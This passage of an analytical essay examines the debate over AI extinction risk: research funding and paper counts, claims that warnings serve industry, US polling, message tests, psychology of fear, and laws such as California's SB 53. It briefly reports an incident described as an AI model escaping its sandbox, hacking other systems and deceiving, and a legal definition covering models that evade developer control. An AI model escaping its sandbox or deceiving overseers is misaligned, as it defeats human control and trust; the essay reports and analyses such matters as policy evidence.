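Work on extinction risk has richer funders. According to Müller and Spielkamp in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper of the European nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Effective altruists, who try to calculate how to do the most good, founded Open Philanthropy. The sum is far larger than the grants above, but its size doesn't show that the money was diverted from problems such as algorithmic discrimination. If Open Philanthropy hadn't been concerned about superintelligence, it might have spent the money on malaria or pandemics instead. The diversion claim is more plausible for a government research agency with a fixed budget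 for AI.

Counts of published papers give some evidence on whether safety draws talent away from ethics. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 percent of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. Ethics papers, which deal with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, grew from 318 to 1,213 but stayed between 5 and 7 percent of the total. Safety has therefore overtaken ethics without shrinking it. Ethics might still have grown faster without the competition, because a student who might have worked on fairness in 2019 may well have chosen safety in 2024.

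Little of this growth came from research directly about extinction. Of the 2,182 safety papers Silva identified, only 28 dealt with the control of AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters dealt with the inner workings of models, attempts to break their safeguards, or training them to behave as intended. Some researchers do this work because they fear extinction, but much of it is also useful to a company that only wants to prevent embarrassing chatbot responses.

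Silva makes a stronger complaint, about the meaning of "safety". Leading developers' safety frameworks list the dangers that oblige a company to act. Most include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no threshold for discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. A model that treats Black job applicants unfairly could therefore pass all of its developer's safety tests. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the study's definitions classify most work on social bias as ethics. But even among 254 papers on race, only three used the vocabulary of safety to describe the harm.

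A survey of people's worries would not detect this kind of crowding out. It may be harmless, just as a hospital's fire regulations can safely omit medical negligence because other rules cover it. It is harmful if the safety framework is the only thing that binds the company, which is more likely in a country where laws against algorithmic discrimination are collapsing.

The people who study the two kinds of danger seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community. Just 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two communities. Removing the 200 best-connected authors from the map raised the share of collaborations within one community to 89.7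 percent. The communities are less separate than these numbers suggest, however, because 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields.

Many ethics researchers believe that safety research takes money and attention from people whom AI is already hurting. Many engineers find ethicists' calls for justice or inclusion hard to turn into changes to a model. Personal remarks have made the dispute worse. Silva quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who, when asked about biometric surveillance, said that once we're all extinct, the other issues "cease to even matter". People who work on those issues could reasonably hear this as a demand to step aside.

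The dispute is also about history. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, whose work Silva draws on, trace the intellectual roots of AI safety to the eugenics movement and its ranking of people by intelligence. Such origins might help explain why the field overlooks some groups of people, but they wouldn't be evidence that a superintelligence would be safe.

Müller and Spielkamp think work on extinction risk and work on present harms could in principle inform each other. They doubt this will happen while people who fear extinction count every generation that might ever live, because that total outweighs any present harm. But the case for reducing the risk doesn't depend on those generations, as Jones's figures show. Both communities want outsiders to be able to see how models work and humans to be able to overrule them, so they can support the same audit law even if they disagree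 about why it matters.

### How a warning could serve a company

Extinction warnings might serve the AI industry even if they don't draw attention away from present harms. Critics give three reasons. The warnings advertise AI, because a technology that could wipe out humanity must be powerful. They encourage rules that only large companies can afford to follow. And they shift the blame for harm from companies to machines.

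*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, cigarette executives met and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have found a better method: talking about future dangers to make present ones look small. In March 2023 some of them, including Elon Musk, called for a pause in developing new models, but none of them paused. At the time, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which dealt with documented problems such as discrimination. Within months the president of the European Commission was repeating the extinction warning and praising voluntary rules.

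The order of events suggests that the warning caused the change, but doesn't show it. Officials may have favored voluntary rules for other reasons, including fear of falling behind the United States and China. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that executives agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting. He writes that they probably noticed the story worked and used it.

He also points out that the nuclear industry always played down the risks of its reactors. This counts against the claim that warnings are good advertising, since one would expect other industries to use them too if they helped sales. But danger and usefulness may be more closely linked in AI. The risk of an explosion doesn't make a reactor more useful, whereas a system clever enough to outwit its makers could presumably do a lot of profitable work. Philip Ball describes this appeal in his Prospect article *We're all going to die,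 but not from AI*, arguing that the companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations are dangerous precisely because they are products of genius.

Warnings in documents for investors are an imperfect test of this idea. A company that warns the public of extinction but warns its shareholders only of lawsuits would look insincere. But a company that warns its shareholders of catastrophe may be doing so only because its lawyers list remote dangers to prevent later lawsuits from investors who claim they were misled. The rest of the prospectus, which is written to sell shares, also counteracts such a warning.

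The second reason, about regulation, is easier to check because lobbying leaves a record. In 2026 OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill on frontier models, which requires audits by outside firms from 2028. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, the company had opposed similar bills but now welcomed the prospect of a few large states setting a standard for the whole country. This fits the theory of regulatory capture in one respect, since a big company can pay for audits and would much prefer one set of rules to fifty.

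OpenAI's earlier opposition to such laws fits the charge less well. If its chief executive signed the extinction statement in 2023 to get them, it is strange that the company then resisted them. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI didn't want the laws, came to expect them anyway, and chose a version it could accept. The duties also fall on the developers of frontier models, so they mainly burden the incumbents. They might deter a rival from growing large enough to be covered, but they don't stop a small firm from entering the market.

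Müller and Spielkamp give a different account of the companies' interest, writing that extinction is a convenient risk to worry about because it doesn't threaten anyone's profits. If AI remains controllable, business continues, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. This is true of the disaster itself, but some of the proposed remedies would threaten profits. Voluntary commitments and research grants cost a company little, whereas the prohibition on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute demands, or the halt that Barnett and Scher want, would end the most ambitious part of its business. A company therefore gains from extinction warnings only if it can steer the response towards the cheaper remedies.

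Critics also worry about who has access to politicians. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about extinction have had influence in Washington, but not that they used it on behalf of companies. A philanthropist who wants AI developers to slow down has different interests from the developers' shareholders.

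Academic writing offers evidence for the third reason, about blame. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that nearly all presented AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities simply grow, with almost no discussion of who owns the data centres or pays for the chips. This framing shifts blame from the company to the machine. But warnings about extinction can also hold companies responsible. Coxon accused the companies by name of gambling with our lives, and the California bill that Soares advised on would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm.

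Bareis and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone who warns about AI has a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to it. The answer varies from person to person. Altman had an obvious interest. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested. Kasirzadeh signed the 2023 statement and has since argued for more attention to present harms. People outside the companies can still gain things such as fame, book sales or grants, but the industry argument is not about those interests.

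The distraction hypothesis evidently suits some AI companies too, particularly those that would rather not have their most advanced models regulated. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, said that speculative predictions shouldn't crowd out more immediate challenges. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction an absurd use of the public's time. But Clegg's agreement with Buolamwini is no reason to conclude that she is wrong.

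### Motive, effect and truth

The industry argument is often hard to assess because its proponents shift between three claims: that executives spread the warning in order to profit, that they do profit from it, and that the danger isn't real. Evidence for one claim isn't necessarily evidence for another.

Ball gives up much of the claim about motive. He writes that the companies have been so successful that they now seem to believe the myth themselves. If they believe it, they aren't lying, and comparisons with tobacco executives who concealed what they knew don't apply. The warnings could still benefit the companies, because a sincere executive who thinks that only responsible people should build superintelligence, and that he is one of them, will ask for much the same policies as a cynical one. For anyone deciding on a law, its effect matters more than whether the person who proposed it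 was sincere.

A company's interest in a warning doesn't settle whether the danger is real either. Vaccine manufacturers profit when people fear influenza, and influenza kills people every year. *Humanity in the Age of AI* argues that extinction warnings function more as ideology than as science, but ideas that serve the powerful can still be correct. Showing that AI won't cause extinction requires disputing the warnings' premises about AI, as Richards and colleagues do, and as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

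Motive does matter when a claim can't be checked independently. We don't need to trust vaccine manufacturers about influenza, because hospitals record deaths from it. Estimates of extinction risk have no such check, so their weight depends heavily on the judgement and honesty of the people who give them. A financial interest is a good reason to give an estimate less weight, but not to conclude the opposite. By the same reasoning, an admission that hurts the speaker's employer deserves extra weight. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence is an example, since marketers would not have chosen to tell customers and investors that.

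## How the public responds to extinction warnings

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI could destroy humanity, but very few name AI among the political issues that matter most to them. These answers are compatible because the questions measure different things. *Belief* is how likely a person thinks extinction is. *Concern* is how worried they say they are when asked. *Salience* is how high they rank AI among the problems they care about. *Action* is what they do in response, such as signing a petition or changing their vote. A warning can raise one of these without changing the others.

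### Belief and concern

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, found that 73 percent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent were somewhat concerned.

In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults earlier in September, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Seventeen percent were "almost certain" that it could, and 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. The headline describes most Americans as "terrified", but the poll asked about their beliefs rather than their feelings. When YouGov (2026) let people choose any number of words for their feelings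 about AI that spring, 54 percent chose "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and only 23 percent "scared".

In October 2025 YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Yet 61 percent also thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", according to Android Central. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24 percent of the sample thought it likely that AI would escape human control without ever surpassing human intelligence. These views are compatible, since something can be hard to control without being intelligent, as a virus is, but I doubt that so many respondents had this in mind. Many people probably answer each question separately,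 without a settled view.

Two further polls show how much the results depend on the question. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were by "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in early June 2026, in which 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

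| Date | Measure | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Concern | AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| October 2025 | Belief | AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| June 2026 | Belief | Humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| September 2026 | Belief | Advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds, at least a moderate chance |
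| September 2026 | Concern | Future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The questions in the table are worded differently, so the results don't show that belief halved between October and June and then more than doubled by September. A person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can accept "could potentially threaten," whereas "likely" suggests better than even odds. Some people may also take "destroy humanity" to mean a ruined civilization with survivors, an ambiguity that was a problem in the surveys of AI researchers too. None of the questions mentions a date, so someone who expects machines to replace us in the year 3000 can give the same answer as someone who expects it by 2030.

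These polls also don't show that people have a rogue machine in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent said autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The two findings are compatible because people can have both worries, and Quinnipiac asked only which was greater.

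Support for regulation is even broader than concern about survival. Eighty-six percent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent were opposed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in an October AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers.

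People are less united about stopping AI development. In the Politico poll, 48 percent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 percent chose to slow down. Some people who would accept a pause if it were the only cautious option probably prefer a slowdown when that is also offered.

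### Whether the September warnings changed opinion

The best way to test whether Coxon's post of 8 September changed public concern would be to ask the same question about extinction just before and just after it. The Quinnipiac and Politico figures each come from a single poll, so they can't show a change. YouGov has repeated its 2023 question, and concern has both fallen and risen. It fell from 46 percent in April 2023 to 43 percent that November (YouGov 2023; 1,989 adults), and to 36 percent at the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) then found 37 percent in March and 43 percent in June. With samples of about 1,100 people, a six-point change is close to the largest that chance would produce.

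Extinction warnings were in the news throughout those years, so any concern they raise can apparently fade. In late 2024, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were worried, a higher share than among others.

By 2026 concern had split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed almost level, at 45 percent and then 44 percent. The comparison has only two points in time, so liberal opinion may have shifted well before September. Still, it suggests that extinction risk could become a partisan subject, which it was not in 2023. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar gap in a poll of 18 to 21 September,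 in which 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

General attitudes to AI moved much less. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34 percent expected the reverse, little changed from March. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned than excited. The share who are more concerned jumped from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, then hardly moved, and was again 52 percent in June 2026. In Gallup's polling (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent, but this only returned it to its 2023 level.

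The public was already uneasy about AI before the warnings of September 2026. The warnings may have made some people, especially liberals, more worried about the worst outcomes, but there is no sign that they changed most Americans' overall view of AI or their views on regulating it. In YouGov's survey that spring, 75 percent already wanted AI to be more regulated, so the warnings can't be the main reason majorities wanted more regulation in September.

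### Why belief does not make AI a leading issue

In the June 2026 poll that Jain describes, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. A quarter of all voters thought so but did not name AI as one of their two top issues. That leaves about 2 percent of all voters, or roughly 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely, who did name it, compared with 6 percent of voters overall. The 7 percent could be a few points off because the poll figures are rounded, but belief in extinction seems to make very little difference to whether voters consider AI a top issue.

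Some people surely don't mean what they say about extinction in surveys. A person who has never thought about the subject may say "somewhat likely" to get to the next question. But people can also sincerely believe in the risk and still give it low priority. Voters asked for their top two issues tend to name ones where they expect politicians to differ or to act soon. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI. A voter who is terrified of superintelligence but sees no difference between the candidates has little reason to vote on it.

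How people respond also depends on how close the danger feels. In YouGov's survey from the spring of 2026, 61 percent expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19 percent expected it to affect their own lives a lot. Forty-six percent thought its effects on society would be negative, while 28 percent thought its effects on themselves would be. Jain argues that a danger people don't see in their own lives stays theoretical to them, and that opinion could move quickly once it becomes real. Jain gives the example of abortion, where polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* didn't show how much the decision would hurt Republicans in 2022.

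People can agree that something should be a priority without making it their own. In July 2023, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, which calls for making the risk a "global priority". Agreeing requires no trade-off, since a respondent can also agree about pandemics, nuclear war and many other dangers. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* gives a better indication of what AI brings to mind, because it reported Britons' first thoughts on the subject in 2023. Eighteen percent thought first of the risk to humanity's survival, and 50 percent thought of everyday matters such as jobs. This was in the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit, when extinction was front-page news.

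The public also sees likely causes of extinction other than AI. When YouGov (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three, 55 percent chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic. More people worry about other harms from technology than about extinction. In another YouGov survey, 41 percent were concerned that some technology would end the human race, but 84 percent were concerned about its effects on misinformation and 83 percent about its effects on privacy.

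SmarterArticles finds it strange that people who fear extinction keep using AI, and notes that 85 percent of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. I find this less strange, because a person who stops asking a chatbot for recipes loses the recipes without changing the chance of extinction. A better measure of action is whether these people write to their representatives or join a campaign, but polls rarely record that.

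### Jobs, children and extinction compared

Campaigners who want more action have tested which warnings work best. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that campaigns should not lead with extinction. They take the danger seriously, but say that three years of prominent warnings have not produced a mass movement. They want campaigners to talk about jobs and children to win policies that would also reduce the gravest risks.

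An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least.

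Of the six kinds of message, those about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The advantage of this method is that participants can't rate everything highly, whereas they can on a scale of one to five.

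However, the scores are only relative. If 3 percent of people would sign a petition without reading any argument, 8 percent after reading about extinction, 10 percent after reading about children and 12 percent after reading about jobs, extinction would rank last even though it more than doubled the number of signatures. If the figures were instead 3, 3, 3.5 and 4 percent, the ranking would be the same, but the extinction message would have no effect and the others very little. Telling these cases apart requires a control group that reads no message, which the study did not have. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore go beyond their evidence when they call existential risk messages "ineffective".

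An average ranking can also hide a strong response from a minority. If one reader in fifty finds the extinction message overwhelming and the rest are indifferent, the message will rank poorly, but one adult in fifty would be an enormous movement. The people who work on extinction risk now presumably come from such a minority, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote about their own readers.

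With only three messages per theme, the wording of a single message can also affect a theme's score. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that left its user doubting what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average. Without it, the average would have been zero, meaning that people picked the theme's messages as best and as worst about equally often. A better-worded message about extinction might have raised that theme's score too, though the researchers think the theme matters more than the wording.

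In the study's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain. The message about jobs may therefore not be the one that makes people act, even though they find it the most compelling reason to act. The same paper reports that about 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, similar to the 57 percent who are concerned about its effect on jobs. Jobs rank higher only when people have to choose between the two.

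### An incident against executives' warnings

Other research suggests that people respond better to catastrophic warnings that come with an example. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial up or down as they listened to show their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests.

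In the July round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By the second round in August, news had emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. Engagious summarises it as an OpenAI model "escaping its 'sandbox,' hacking others, and engaging in deception". A sandbox is a closed environment where developers can run a program without it affecting anything outside.

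Engagious replaced the executives in the script with this story. Most participants had not heard it, and many were horrified. Risks that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed plausible, including to conservatives.

This result is encouraging for campaigners, but it is weak evidence about what caused the response. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the scripts, and it changed other things between the rounds. In the August script, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. Focus groups are also small. The participants were responding to a simplified story that Engagious wrote to persuade them, so their horror isn't evidence of how serious the incident was.

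Still, an incident could plausibly persuade people whom an executive can't. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A listener who distrusts Altman can dismiss his warning as advertising, as 26 percent did in the Politico poll when asked about AI leaders' warnings in general. A break-in is harder to dismiss that way. The incident supports one premise of the argument for loss of control, that an AI can get around the limits its developers set. Much more would have to be true for AI to kill everyone, so a listener who infers extinction from the incident alone has been influenced by more than the evidence.

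In the July round, participants supported six proposed measures, including mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than the general idea of "more regulation". If these responses are typical, campaigners don't need to convince people that AI could cause extinction to win their support for such rules. Convincing them might still lead them to give the issue higher priority or to support measures that cost more.

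### An hour with an advocate

The message tests used a few sentences or a short script, but Nate Soares had more than an hour at a Harvard event in March 2026. He argued for about 13 minutes that superintelligence would kill everyone, then discussed the argument with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin's *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

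Survey participants twice estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Each time, they chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent. The mean estimate, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

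The study can't show how an ordinary audience would react, because its audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and most of them already thought the danger was serious. Without a comparison group, it also can't separate the effect of the arguments from people's wish to give the answer the speaker plainly wanted, although the survey was anonymous. About 180 people attended, and those who left unpersuaded may not have filled in the second form.

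Newcomers changed their views most, as one would expect if they were learning something, and nobody seems to have recoiled from hearing about human extinction. This group's beliefs also changed much more easily than one might expect from an hour's talk. Agreement that extinction risk should be a global priority rose only from 93 to 96 percent because it had little room to rise, but the share who *strongly* agreed rose from 73 to 85 percent. The study did not follow up on whether participants took any action.

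### Explanations from psychology

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations, some better than others, for why people might carry on as before after hearing that everyone could die.

One explanation for why people dismiss extinction warnings is that they avoid reminders of death. Terror management theory holds that thinking about our own mortality makes us anxious, and that we protect ourselves by clinging to our existing view of the world. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about another topic. Everyone then rates an essay that praises their country and one that attacks it. In the classic results, people who had written about death favoured the patriotic essay more strongly. On this theory, a message like "everyone dies" makes listeners defensive, so they dismiss it.

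The experimental evidence for the theory has turned out to be shaky. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein and colleagues (2022) had 21 laboratories repeat one of the classic studies with 2,220 participants in total. The effect did not appear, whether or not the laboratories followed a procedure that experts on the theory had helped to design. Defenders of the theory objected that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than the plan required, and that the effect returned in part of the data when these laboratories were excluded. Because researchers dispute whether the effect exists at all, it is not a promising foundation for a communications strategy.

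Even if the effect is real, it concerns how people judge essays about their country, and it doesn't follow that they ignore warnings about AI. More direct evidence suggests that people do respond to such warnings. In Hoes and Gilardi's randomized experiments, headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing such harm. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples totalling over 27,000 people and found that frightening messages generally do change attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effects were larger when the message also told people what they could do about the danger. Most of those messages were about health, where the remedy is usually something like getting vaccinated or not smoking. Warnings about superintelligence seldom offer such a simple remedy, and I suspect this explains more of the inaction than fear of death does.

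Trippenbach and colleagues also blame exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. A pond weed that doubles daily and covers the pond on day 30 covered only half of it on day 29, which surprises many people. Someone who makes this mistake about AI will think that superintelligence is further off than it is. The bias is well established, but it would explain a lack of belief or urgency, and the public does not lack belief in the danger. Sixty-four percent of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and most respondents to the 2025 Yahoo poll expected it to escape control.

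Their other explanation is that extinction is abstract and unconnected to anything people have lived through. They cite the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, but a finding about memory doesn't establish anything about petitions. Extinction is also personal in one sense, because everyone who hears the warning would die in it. Still, the general idea fits the evidence better than the other explanations do. It fits both the effect of the Hugging Face story and the gap between what people expect for society and what they expect for themselves.

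It also fits with the availability heuristic, our habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Trippenbach and colleagues use it to explain why internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through all the extinction warnings but rose in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. They worry, however, that *The Terminator* makes loss of control look like fantasy. When Engagious's participants heard the Hugging Face story, they brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The firm thinks this may be because the August script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood. Perhaps a film makes an event easy to imagine, but people then need a real case to find it credible.

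Nuclear war seems to count against the view that people can't engage with the end of the world. The television film *The Day After* helped change opinion about it in 1983, although no full nuclear war had ever happened. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that audiences knew about Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is plausible, but it narrows their conclusion to the claim that extinction is hard to campaign on while nothing like it has occurred. Incidents such as the one at Hugging Face could change that.

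### How bad people think extinction would be

Warnings of extinction also rest on the moral assumption that the end of the species would be much worse than a catastrophe with survivors. Parfit held this view but expected most people to disagree. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested that prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, with about 2,500 participants in Britain and the United States. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants agreed that total extinction was the worst. The main test was whether they saw a greater difference between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead, or between 80 percent dead and everyone dead.

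The philosopher Derek Parfit predicted that most people would see a greater difference between no catastrophe and one that kills nearly everyone than between that catastrophe and extinction. Study participants mostly judged as he predicted. Only about a quarter thought the difference between 80 percent of people dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying. The rest did not consider extinction uniquely bad, although participants did think that humanity ought to prevent it.

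The researchers then varied the story to find out why. Nearly half of participants judged extinction to be uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe made people infertile without killing anyone. About half did when the text reminded them of the long-term consequences, and about three-quarters did when it said that humanity would otherwise go on to a far better future. Apparently people who hear of a catastrophe think first of the dying, which Torres calls Going Extinct, and which is nearly as terrible when 80 percent of people die as when everyone does. They can also see that a future has been lost, which falls under what Torres calls Being Extinct, but usually only after someone points it out.

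Later work by Caviola, Althaus, Mogensen and Goodwin (2022), *Population ethical intuitions*, supports this reading. In nine experiments with almost 5,800 people, participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, rather than morally neutral. They also thought that a population needs more happy than unhappy people to be good on the whole. So lay people give weight to lives that don't exist yet, and how bad they think extinction would be depends on how they expect those lives to go.

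None of these experiments was about AI, and judging outcomes on a page is not the same as paying to prevent them. But the results give campaigners a reason not to rely on the word "extinction" alone. Most listeners probably don't consider "AI could kill everyone" much worse than "AI could kill billions", and the second claim is easier to defend. The ranking of messages by Trippenbach and colleagues is consistent with this, since messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk. Campaigners who think the loss of the future matters most will have to describe a future worth having. This may be difficult when 53 percent of their audience expect AI to do them more harm than good.

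## What policymakers have done with the extinction framing

Politicians have been readier to say "extinction" in speeches than to write it into law. When officials wrote rules, they mostly referred to "catastrophic" or "systemic" risk, with thresholds that a regulator or court could apply. It is harder to tell how much the extinction warnings influenced those rules. A government may act because of the warnings, cite them to support something it was already doing, or act for other reasons, such as hacking incidents, an election or rivalry with China.

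### The speeches and summit of 2023

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis and colleagues give this as an example of the extinction narrative "materializing in policy decisions". But the Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Parliament had voted in June 2023 for rules on the large general models behind chatbots. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 explains those rules better than the speech does, since the speech came after them. Von der Leyen also proposed an international panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one for climate change, and the warning may have influenced that proposal more.

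Extinction warnings probably helped bring about the British government's AI Safety Summit. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. He announced the summit two weeks later. In a speech shortly before it opened, he quoted the extinction statement and said that in the most extreme case humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he told people not to lose sleep over it. He had other motives too, since he wanted Britain to lead in a new technology and had to call an election within fifteen months.

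Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction. The milder wording probably made it easier for so many governments to sign. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test new models. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds.

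### What the law counts as a catastrophe

Extinction framing most directly influenced a California bill, SB 1047, which Soares had wanted to be more explicit. Bareis and colleagues say that the Center for AI Safety helped draft it, and they quote a description of its purpose as reducing the risk from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". But the bill itself dealt with "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

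Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when a small model in a hospital or power grid might be more dangerous. He also said it could give the public a false sense of security. But he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. AI companies and several members of Congress had lobbied against the bill, so his stated reasons may not be the whole explanation.

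A year later to the day, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
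- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The last item puts the premise of the loss-of-control argument into law. Large developers must publish their plans for managing these risks and report serious incidents to the state. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls counts as a reportable incident if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher. Such incidents must be reported even if nobody has died, so the rule resembles the near-miss reporting that Kasirzadeh proposed.

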